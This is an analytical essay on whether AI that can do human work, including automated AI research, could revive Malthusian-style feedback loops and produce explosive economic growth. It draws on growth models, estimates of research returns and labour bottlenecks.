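The industrial transition left human labour as the main input that economies cannot increase at will. Companies can buy more machines, but countries no longer raise more workers as they get richer. If AI systems and robots could do people's work, companies could expand the workforce by building more of them. The feedback between output and population that Kremer described might then start again, with machines in place of people.

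### The old loop with machines in it

Davidson writes total labour as human labour plus AI labour. If a company invents robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person, part of each year's output can pay for more robots, which produce more output and more ideas. Labour can then accumulate, as it did in Malthusian economies, where more grain meant more surviving children.

He reaches the same conclusion by treating AI as a kind of capital. If a country keeps handing out laptops, extra ones eventually add nothing because nobody is free to use them. An AI system can replace both the laptop and its user, so additional AI systems remain useful.

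The table combines Korinek's comparison of scarce inputs with Davidson's account of growth in each era.

| Era | Scarce input | What output can buy more of | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Land | People and tools | Total output accelerates, income per person barely moves |
| Industrial | Human labour | Machines | Income per person grows steadily |
| AI that can do any job | Perhaps land, energy and materials | Machines and AI workers | Total output accelerates, and so does output per person |

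In 2021 Davidson put the chance of developing such AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30 percent. He thought that if it arrived, there was more than a one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow. Together these estimates gave a little over a 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century. AI's rapid progress since then is mostly relevant to the first estimate, because the second depends on economics.

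### Does the condition for acceleration hold?

In Jones's model, a Malthusian economy accelerates if the contribution of ideas is larger than land's exponent. The test also works for other economies if we replace land's exponent with the combined exponent of everything that output cannot buy more of:

contribution of ideas > share of fixed inputs

Erdil and Besiroglu use it in this form. With their figure of 0.32 for ideas, the combined share of the inputs that output can buy must exceed 0.68.

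The β of 3.4 that Bloom and colleagues reported in 2017 gives a slightly lower figure of 1/3.4, or about 0.29. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites a higher estimate of about 0.6 by Ekerdt and Wu, who account for the fall in researchers' average ability as research expands. AI would avoid this fall because a company can run many copies of its best model.

The table shows the contribution of ideas minus the share of fixed inputs. A positive number means that growth accelerates.

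| Economy | Share of fixed inputs | Ideas at 0.29 | Ideas at 0.32 | Ideas at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian, with land at one-third | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.27 |
| Today, when output can buy machines but not workers | 0.67 | −0.37 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| AI does all work, resources at 10% | 0.10 | +0.19 | +0.22 | +0.50 |
| AI does all work, resources at 5% | 0.05 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.55 |

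Whether the Malthusian economy passes the test depends on rounding. Trammell and Korinek round the estimate from Bloom and colleagues to one-third, which would make the difference exactly zero. Today's economy fails on all three estimates. The economies in the last two rows pass on all three, so the case for acceleration under full automation depends less on the value for ideas than the case for past acceleration does.

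It is more sensitive to the share of fixed inputs. With ideas at 0.32 and resources at 7 percent, growth accelerates only if work that machines can't do earns less than a quarter of all income. (Whether a few hard tasks could keep that share high is a separate question.)

Some evidence supports the low resource share. Eden and Kuruc, cited by Trammell and Korinek, estimate that it is below 5 percent and not noticeably rising. According to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product*, American farming, forestry and mining produced $674 billion of output in 2024, or about 2.3 percent of the economy. This is only a rough check, because it includes the wages and machinery in those industries and leaves out the land under cities.

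However, the table assumes that income shares stay constant, and all these figures describe an economy in which labour is scarce and expensive. If workers became cheap to build, whatever remained scarce could earn a larger share of income. Korinek suggests that housing, energy and food might become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labour. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines cannot adequately substitute for some fixed resource, that resource's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent and growth stops.

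### How fast would growth become?

Even if growth accelerates, it may do so very slowly. With ideas at 0.32 and resources at 5 percent, the equations imply that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 12 to 16 percent, depending on whether research uses a fixed fraction of AI workers or of output. In Roodman's fit to the historical record, each doubling raised it by 46 percent. At the slower pace, going from 3 to 30 percent growth would take at least 15 doublings, by which point the economy would be more than 30,000 times its present size.

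So forecasts of explosive growth within a few decades cannot rest on this feedback alone. They need growth to jump when output becomes able to buy workers. Trammell and Korinek show how large the jump could eventually be if technology improves at a constant rate:

long-run growth of output = growth of technology / share of fixed inputs

If technology improves by 1 percent a year and the human workforce is constant, today's economy grows by 1.5 percent a year. If AI does all the work and resources receive 5 percent of income, the same improvement in technology makes the economy grow by 20 percent a year.

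But the economy might take a very long time to get there. In this model, the growth rate of the machine stock, before subtracting wear, rises each year by at most 1 percent of itself, so that rate would take at least about 70 years to double. In the meantime, the initial cost of building AI workers matters most.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate this for an economy without any technological progress. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 multiplied by the saving rate to the power of 10/7. Rearranged, with an allowance for wear, their model gives

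growth = 0.3 × saving rate × (150,000 / cost per worker)^0.7 − yearly wear

The table uses a saving rate of 20 percent, which is normal for a Western country.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth with no wear | Growth if 30% of the stock wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | The AI workforce cannot sustain itself |
| $40,000 | 15% | The AI workforce cannot sustain itself |
| $15,000 | 30% | 0% |
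| $5,000 | 65% | 35% |

They estimate the cost at $15,000, assuming 2023 chip prices and software as efficient as the human brain, which Joseph Carlsmith estimates performs about 10^15 computations per second. Carlsmith's higher estimate is ten times as large, which moves the cost to the top row.

The bigger difficulty is that chips wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu got $15,000 by spreading the cost of a chip and its electricity over three years of use, so the figure is closer to the cost of one year's work than to the price of a worker who lasts for years. On the same assumptions, the chips and three years of electricity for one worker cost about $40,000. At 2023 prices, AI workers would have worn out faster than the economy could replace them. Erdil and Besiroglu note that computing costs were halving about every two and a half years, which would bring $40,000 down to $5,000 in seven and a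 half years. Their estimate leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000.

Their model shows that cheap AI workers could lead to explosive growth even without new ideas, but it doesn't establish that they are already cheap enough.

### How AI workers differ from people

Raising a worker takes most of two decades, whereas a company can train an AI system once and copy it onto every suitable chip it has. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's Nvidia AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, capacity grows about 130 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent for the fastest-growing human communities.

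Robots multiply much more slowly. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) report that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. They guess that robots able to build more robots, with plenty of AI to direct them, might double in about a year using current physical technology. They expect AI to direct human workers before then, which they estimate could raise physical output about tenfold. This estimate multiplies three guesses: twice the output from each worker, three times from better-run firms, and twice as many people in manual jobs. I would not put much weight on it, partly because today's best firms are also better equipped, not just better run.

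Unlike Malthusian parents, the owners of an AI company build another worker when they expect it to earn more than it costs. No obvious equivalent of the demographic transition would slow the growth in AI workers, unless owners chose to spend their growing incomes instead of investing them.

In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, the return on saving rises as machines become more productive. Under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving never falls fast enough to stop the acceleration. It could fall that fast only if people became much less willing to postpone consumption as they got richer. The result therefore depends on an assumption about the tastes of people far richer than anyone alive. An economist in 1800 could have assumed just as reasonably that richer families would go on having more children, but fertility later fell as incomes rose.

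Governments could also limit the number of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu think this unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country that held back would miss out on so much. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and craftsmen from the 1780s until Parliament gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about whether countries would restrict a technology they all considered dangerous.

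Another difference is that extra people consume as well as produce. If the population and the economy both double, everyone can go on living as before. But extra AI workers have to produce more for the same number of human customers, who may not want ten times as much of what they already have. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder if AI can't also speed up invention. But they argue that raising everyone's income to that of the richest residents of their own country would multiply output many times without any new technology.

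Finally, AI workers need chips, electricity and buildings instead of food. Current use is far below the physical limits. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and Trammell and Korinek put human energy use at less than a five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the surface. If land use grew in proportion to output, output could grow nearly 70-fold before it filled the habitable land, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent a year. The speed at which people can build power stations and factories is a more immediate concern. China's economy has grown by about 10 percent a year for decades and by about 15 percent in its best years, so 30 percent growth would require building at twice the fastest pace that Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

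### Escaping labour as England escaped land

*Explosive growth from substitution*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could free production from its dependence on labour, as coal and steam freed much of it from its dependence on land. Software and other information industries have grown for decades but still depend on people, much as English cities and workshops grew before 1800 while land was still scarce.

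The parallel is somewhat persuasive. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's exponent roughly halved. If AI did all work, the share of fixed inputs could fall from about 0.67 to 0.10 or less, a much larger change. Trammell and Korinek also find a threshold like the one for factories in Hansen and Prescott's model. If machines can do every job at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines never improve.

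But the essay overstates the historical half of the comparison by treating the switch away from land as enough to produce the growth that followed. In Hansen and Prescott's model, that switch alone adds only 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in income per person.

The essay's more useful proposal is to measure how much human work goes into producing AI. Labour's share of national income hasn't fallen much in the 2020s, so AI has not yet made the whole economy less dependent on people. It might do so later if AI services grew to make up most of the economy and took very little human work to produce. Plenty of people track the first condition. To measure the second, the essay suggests tracing spending on AI back through software developers, chip designers, chip factories, the makers of their equipment, builders and power companies, and adding up the wages at each stage. If wages account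 for most of that spending, the economy can turn output into more AI only by hiring more people.

No one seems to have seriously estimated what share of a chip's price goes to wages, and a low share could reflect high profits rather than machines replacing workers. Suppose that a chip takes $6,000 of human work to make. If it sells for $15,000, wages are 40 percent of the price. If a shortage pushes the price up to $30,000, wages fall to 20 percent, although machines have not replaced anybody. The wage share would be informative only after adjusting for unusual profits, which are common when buyers compete for scarce chips.

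### How much of the loop is running?

Companies are turning output into AI capacity. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large American and Chinese companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027 (reported in Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

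The supply of computing capacity has not kept up with spending on it. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In 2024 Korinek put the price of one of Nvidia's most advanced chips at around $60,000, which was high partly because so few factories could make them. He expected the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years, since chips, unlike land, are reproducible.

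So far, this growth has come mostly from diverting resources from the rest of the economy. In Davidson's loop, AI workers produce extra output, which pays for more AI workers. At present, much of the money comes from investors or from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, and people still build most of the data centres and power plants. The nine companies' spending is a little under 1 percent of world output. If it kept growing by 60 percent a year, it would reach a quarter of world output in about eight years, which is roughly the share the world now invests in everything. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, so its growth would slow unless AI had made the economy grow faster.

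The AI workforce that existing chips could support is also small relative to the human one. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is close to the number of human researchers in the world, so it could matter a great deal for invention, but it is only about 0.3 percent of the number of workers.

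### What would happen to wages?

In a Malthusian economy, wages settled at the cost of raising a replacement worker. If AI could do any job, competition would hold wages near the cost of a machine that did the same work, and that could be less than a person needs to live on.

Wages wouldn't necessarily fall. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If robots have the same skills as people and the economy can expand without limit, average wages are unchanged once investment has caught up. If their skills differ, people gain overall by specialising in what they do relatively well. Wages can still fall if owners move equipment from human workers to robots, or if land and other resources are limited. If a resource is fixed and robots are perfect substitutes for people, wages stagnate or fall as robots multiply, much as English wages fell when the population grew.

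Early changes in wages may also be a misleading guide to later ones. Korinek describes a simulation he made with Donghyun Suh in which AI takes over every task within 20 years. Wages rise at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't yet do, and then collapse before automation is complete. Output growth settles at 18 percent a year. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks at once but some always remain for people. Wages fall and then recover as the economy builds enough machines to make human labour scarce again.

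Some demand for human labour could last even if machines could do every job, for example in childcare, sport and religion, where customers may care that a human does the work. Korinek also points out that a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate workers for lower wages. Malthusian workers were poor because output per person was low. Full automation would make it high, but people who own no share of the machines would benefit only if governments or owners gave them some of the output.

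## Can automated research sustain accelerating growth?

Even if AI did all the work in the economy, growth might accelerate slowly. If ideas stayed as hard to find as they are in the United States today, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by only 12 to 16 percent. Research on AI itself could accelerate much faster, because it can expand without new factories or more people. When researchers find a way to run an AI system on half the computing power, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and those researchers can look for the next improvement.

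### Software that enlarges its own workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the growth of software quality with an equation like the one Jones used for ideas:

yearly gain in A = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software quality, such as how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work.

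Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort E grows in proportion to software efficiency A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β. Researchers often write this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.

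This is Kremer's loop with software in place of farming, but the condition for accelerating growth is stricter. When land had an exponent of one-third, a 1 percent improvement in farming supported about 3 percent more people, so growth accelerated if the contribution of ideas was above one-third. A 1 percent improvement in software supports only 1 percent more AI researchers, so the contribution has to be above 1. Estimates for the whole US economy are around 0.3, far below 1, so software can sustain accelerating growth this way only if it is much easier to improve than most things.

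Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that software quality at first doubles every 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate for the efficiency of training AI systems. With this λ and β, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

| Doublings so far | Software quality | Months elapsed | Speed of progress |
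|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.3 | 11.4 |

After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. But only about two months later, at month 19, the same formula gives infinite software quality, which is impossible, so the model must stop being accurate by then.

A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Duplicated work should make output less than double. Kremer's figures had the same problem, with λ at 1.2. If we set λ to 1 and keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The date changes little, but a value that the theory doesn't allow suggests that the estimates reflect something besides researchers.

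The calculation may also underestimate early progress, because it assumes that progress starts at today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, whereas leading AI companies now employ thousands.

### Research fields that help one another

Software is only one of the technologies behind AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive. In this technological loop, for example, better chips make AI researchers cheaper to run, and those researchers can improve both software and chips. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive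 if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

Two sectors can pass this test together when neither would pass it alone. Suppose that doubling total research makes software 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.4 times as powerful. Neither improvement alone doubles the AI workforce, but together they make it 2.1 times as large. The value of r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, which add up to more than 1.

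Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds the loops in this way. It is a rough research note that draws on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, and its figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | About 1 | 50% |
| AI improves chip designs | About 4 | 65% |
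| AI and robots build more chips | Above 1 | 80% |
| All three together | The sum of the above | 90% |

The percentages are judgements, not calculations. The value for chip designs started at about 5, which matches the value implied by Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips. Forethought then adjusted it several times, partly because some experts think current chip technology is close to its physical limits.

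The loops with the strongest returns are also the slowest, since a better chip design is useful only after a manufacturer has made the chips. Software improvements can take effect almost at once, but their r is so close to 1 that a small error in the estimate changes whether growth is predicted to keep accelerating.

That may be why a little automation elsewhere matters in Davidson and colleagues' simulation. They calibrated it to trends in AI progress and assumed that AI does all software research, with 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth reaches a singularity within six years. Because the simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, it doesn't predict when the six years would start. It also relies on trends from a period when spending on AI rose very fast.

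The economic loop can operate inside one company long before it shows up in national statistics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how better AI systems bring in revenue, which buys the chips and data for still better systems. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but outside investors still provide most of the money these companies spend, so for now the loop depends on what investors expect AI to earn.

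Davidson and colleagues also allow for tasks that AI can't yet do. These bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. AI therefore never has to do every task, but the share left to people must keep shrinking.

### Population growth for AI researchers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how fast that share has to shrink. The paper starts from a weakness in the usual equation, which treats many poor researchers as equivalent to one good one. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the leading scientist behind OpenAI's first GPT models.

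In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do. Better software can make AI more efficient, so a company gets more work out of the same chips, which Tadepalli compares to population growth for AI researchers. It can also make AI more capable, so that AI can take on tasks that previously needed people. Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough.

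Unless AI becomes more efficient, a fixed number of AI researchers must spread themselves over more and more tasks, and ideas get harder to find faster than research output grows. The tasks that still need humans also limit research output unless AI becomes more capable. With Tadepalli's baseline for how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, and on 90 percent of the tasks at most about 370-fold. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, those limits fall to twofold and tenfold.

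Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency, r, by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Each year, AI systems did about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computing power, and staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. As continuously compounded rates, these are 92 and 86 percent a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR tracks how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the best models complete half the time. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. Combining that trend with the mix of short and long tasks in research gives a return of 3.45, well above the required 1.

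Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Lowering its return by about 6 percent would reduce it to 1 and end the acceleration in the model. When Tadepalli varied every input across its plausible range, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. The ranges only reflect disagreement among weak sources, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion.

The escape from Malthusian stagnation looks equally precarious, since Jones's condition failed by about a hundredth when tested with modern American estimates. In both cases, the feedback is strong enough to take seriously but too close to the threshold for the theory to settle whether growth accelerates.

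Spending on AI research also resembles the rising innovation share in Jones's account of the past. Companies have been adding chips as well as staff, and global AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. They have also changed how they use that capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, and it can rise 100-fold again only if it is still that small.

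These increases raise research effort, but most of them come from decisions to spend more, not from the feedback loop. To forecast progress after spending growth slows, we need to know how much of the recent progress would have happened without the rapid growth in spending.

### Can a few years of data settle the exponent?

Tadepalli lists several estimates of r for software, including the new one.

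| What researchers improved | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments for other AI progress | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and it runs from barely accelerating to extremely fast acceleration.

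Thousands of years of population data did not settle the matter either. Forethought cites world population as an example of r above 1, because each doubling since the year 0 took less time than the last: 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. But if λ and β were constant, each doubling would take the same fraction of the previous one's time, and the actual fractions were 60, 21, 43 and 67 percent. A forecaster in 1760 who extrapolated from the first two doublings would have expected the next to take about 400 years, but it took 140. A forecaster in 1900 who extrapolated from the latest two would have expected 30 years, but it took 60.

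The short history of AI is less of a disadvantage than it seems. World population doubled five times in two thousand years. According to one estimate that Tadepalli uses, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, so efficiency doubled about 16 times. The data on AI are also much better than guesses about ancient populations.

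The more serious problem is that researchers, computing power and software all grew together. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that existing estimates may attribute to software researchers some progress that depended on more chips. If researchers and experiments grew equally fast, and experiments accounted for 40 percent of the effect, the r of 1.39 in their calculation would fall to 0.83 once the number of chips stopped growing, and progress would slow.

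Automated research may not sustain accelerating growth if computing power stops growing. In one study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of AI systems with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the size of the system, and the rest came from changes whose benefits depended on scale. A world with the same number of researchers and no growth in computing power might have seen very little of the total gain.

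Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies had little reason to look for ideas that worked well on a fixed number of chips, because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might start finding such ideas, but we can't tell from the past record how many there are.

Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use software tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If AI became more insightful than the best human scientists, even a huge number of ordinary researchers might not match it.

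Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than all the other inputs combined. Companies could measure this rate. They could also run experiments, which historians of population can't do; Kremer had to rely on rising seas to separate the populations he studied. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

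### Would millions of researchers get in one another's way?

In the usual equation, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to design changes, test them and learn from the results, usually several times.

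How many researchers can usefully work at once depends on what Trammell calls parallelization technology, such as simulators that allow many tests at the same time and systems that divide work among AI agents. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology, then limits research effort.

Suppose r would otherwise be above 1. If these means improve as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has tried to measure which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and observing at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

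AI researchers have advantages over people in coordinating their work. A new copy can start with everything its colleagues know, and it won't leave to found a rival company. Companies may also learn to make copies that think differently from one another, although current copies share many biases. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. After that, progress could again depend on finding better ways to coordinate them.

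Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, raises the related problem of delay. An improvement can speed up further research only after it has passed from one AI system to the next, but the usual equation assumes that this takes no time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A². Over the first four cycles, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. If improvements took effect continuously, the same rule would make A infinite by the end of the first cycle. With cycles of a fixed length, growth is still faster than exponential, but it never reaches a singularity. Ord shows that a singularity requires the cycles to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

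Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. On their figures, the third doubling of software quality takes less than three months and the ninth about 16 days. To keep to this path, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once, or companies would have to keep improving existing models between training runs. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, but there is no direct evidence of how much shorter they can get.

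None of this rules out explosive growth. An 1,800-fold improvement in four cycles would transform the world even without a singularity. But a model that assumes instant feedback can get the timing badly wrong, with the largest error near the end of the path, where most of the progress happens.

### Experiments in software and elsewhere

AI companies need a great deal of computing power as well as ideas to improve their models, because they train many trial models to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 percent.

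An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to full size, each experiment needs more computing power as the best models grow. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models get larger. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments by the same proportion as the computing power needed for the models they are supposed to represent.

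But researchers can already predict some results in large models from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at this. AI could also choose experiments more carefully. Attempts to measure whether extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so its 49 percent does not account for this obstacle.

Outside software, an AI researcher may have to wait for physical processes. A coding agent can change a training program, run it and check whether it improved. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of a vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture it and give it to each patient.

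Fast progress in AI software might not produce fast economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep improving its algorithms, so it could get better and better at software and mathematics without progressing any faster in less tidy kinds of work. Narrow progress might still lead to broad progress, for example if AI researchers found an algorithm that learns from much less data.

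### What happened to AI research in 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. With only high-level human supervision, AI completed 1 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026 and 26 percent in August.

The second figure is more informative because writing code is only one part of research. In Tadepalli's model, under the baseline assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on 26 percent of tasks would multiply research output by only about 2.2. At 80 percent, it would multiply output by about 60. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months therefore matters less for the current speed of research than for how soon AI might take on the remaining tasks.

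Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the loop can already sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

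In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's technical staff said AI made them about four times as productive. The company's best models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. The real gain to research was probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also needs chips.

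However, this is an average over a period in which AI went from barely helping to doing much of the work. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine points, the return would have been about 17 percent per point, enough to pass. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. But according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

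These reports suggest that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but most of them come from the companies themselves. Even a clear speed-up wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. If AI doubled research effort once and then stopped getting more useful to researchers, progress would run at about twice the old speed for a while and then slow down as ideas became harder to find. To distinguish a one-time boost from self-sustaining acceleration, we would need to see progress keep speeding up with each new generation of models while staff and computing power stayed the same, but no leading company has held those two constant.

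## What slowed the effects of earlier technologies, and would it slow AI?

Machines have been taking over human work since the eighteenth century, yet income per person in the United States has grown at about 2 percent a year for the last 150 years. If automation alone made growth accelerate, we should have seen it by now. People who expect AI to accelerate growth have to explain what kept earlier machines from doing so, and why it would not also limit AI.

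### Automation without acceleration

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the latest stage of automation, which began with the spinning jenny and continued with steam engines, electricity and computer chips. They start from Joseph Zeira's model, in which machines take over one task after another. In the long run, as in Trammell and Korinek's formula for fixed inputs, the growth rate of income per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of tasks that people still do. Growth should therefore rise as automation advances.

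That prediction is badly wrong. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), machines did about 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If technology improved by 1 percent a year throughout, growth should have risen from 1.5 to 5.3 percent. The share of income going to the owners of machines and buildings should also have risen from 33 to 81 percent, but it rose only from 35 to 42 percent.

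Aghion and his co-authors explain this with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper, and people spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce. Farming and manufacturing have both shrunk as a share of the economy for this reason. Growth then depends more on work that is "essential and yet hard to improve" than on what machines do well.

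Lighting is an extreme case. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle reports that paying for an hour of comfortable reading light took three hours of work in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now about 2 percent of the British economy, and printing is 0.5 percent. Britain could hardly function without either, but making them even cheaper would add very little to growth.

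### One task left to people

Suppose a workshop makes chairs, and each chair takes ten one-hour tasks. Ten workers can make one chair an hour. Machines then start doing some of the tasks instantly and for free, and the workers split the rest.

| Tasks automated | Tasks still done by hand | Chairs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | Limited only by the number of machines |

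Output is the number of workers divided by the number of tasks they still do. Automating the first task raises output by only 11 percent, while automating the ninth doubles it. After that, even machines a million times better would add nothing, because each chair still takes an hour of human work.

This also explains how automation can continue for centuries without making growth accelerate. If we divide the work finely enough, a workshop that automates 2 percent of its remaining manual work each year grows by about 2 percent a year, whether machines already do a tenth of the work or nine-tenths. But the example doesn't explain why the proportion of remaining manual work automated each year stayed so steady, and AI might raise it.

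Economists call tasks like the tenth one weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made some rubber seals brittle. Making the rest of the shuttle twice as good would not have saved it. Jones also notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

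Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the observation that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

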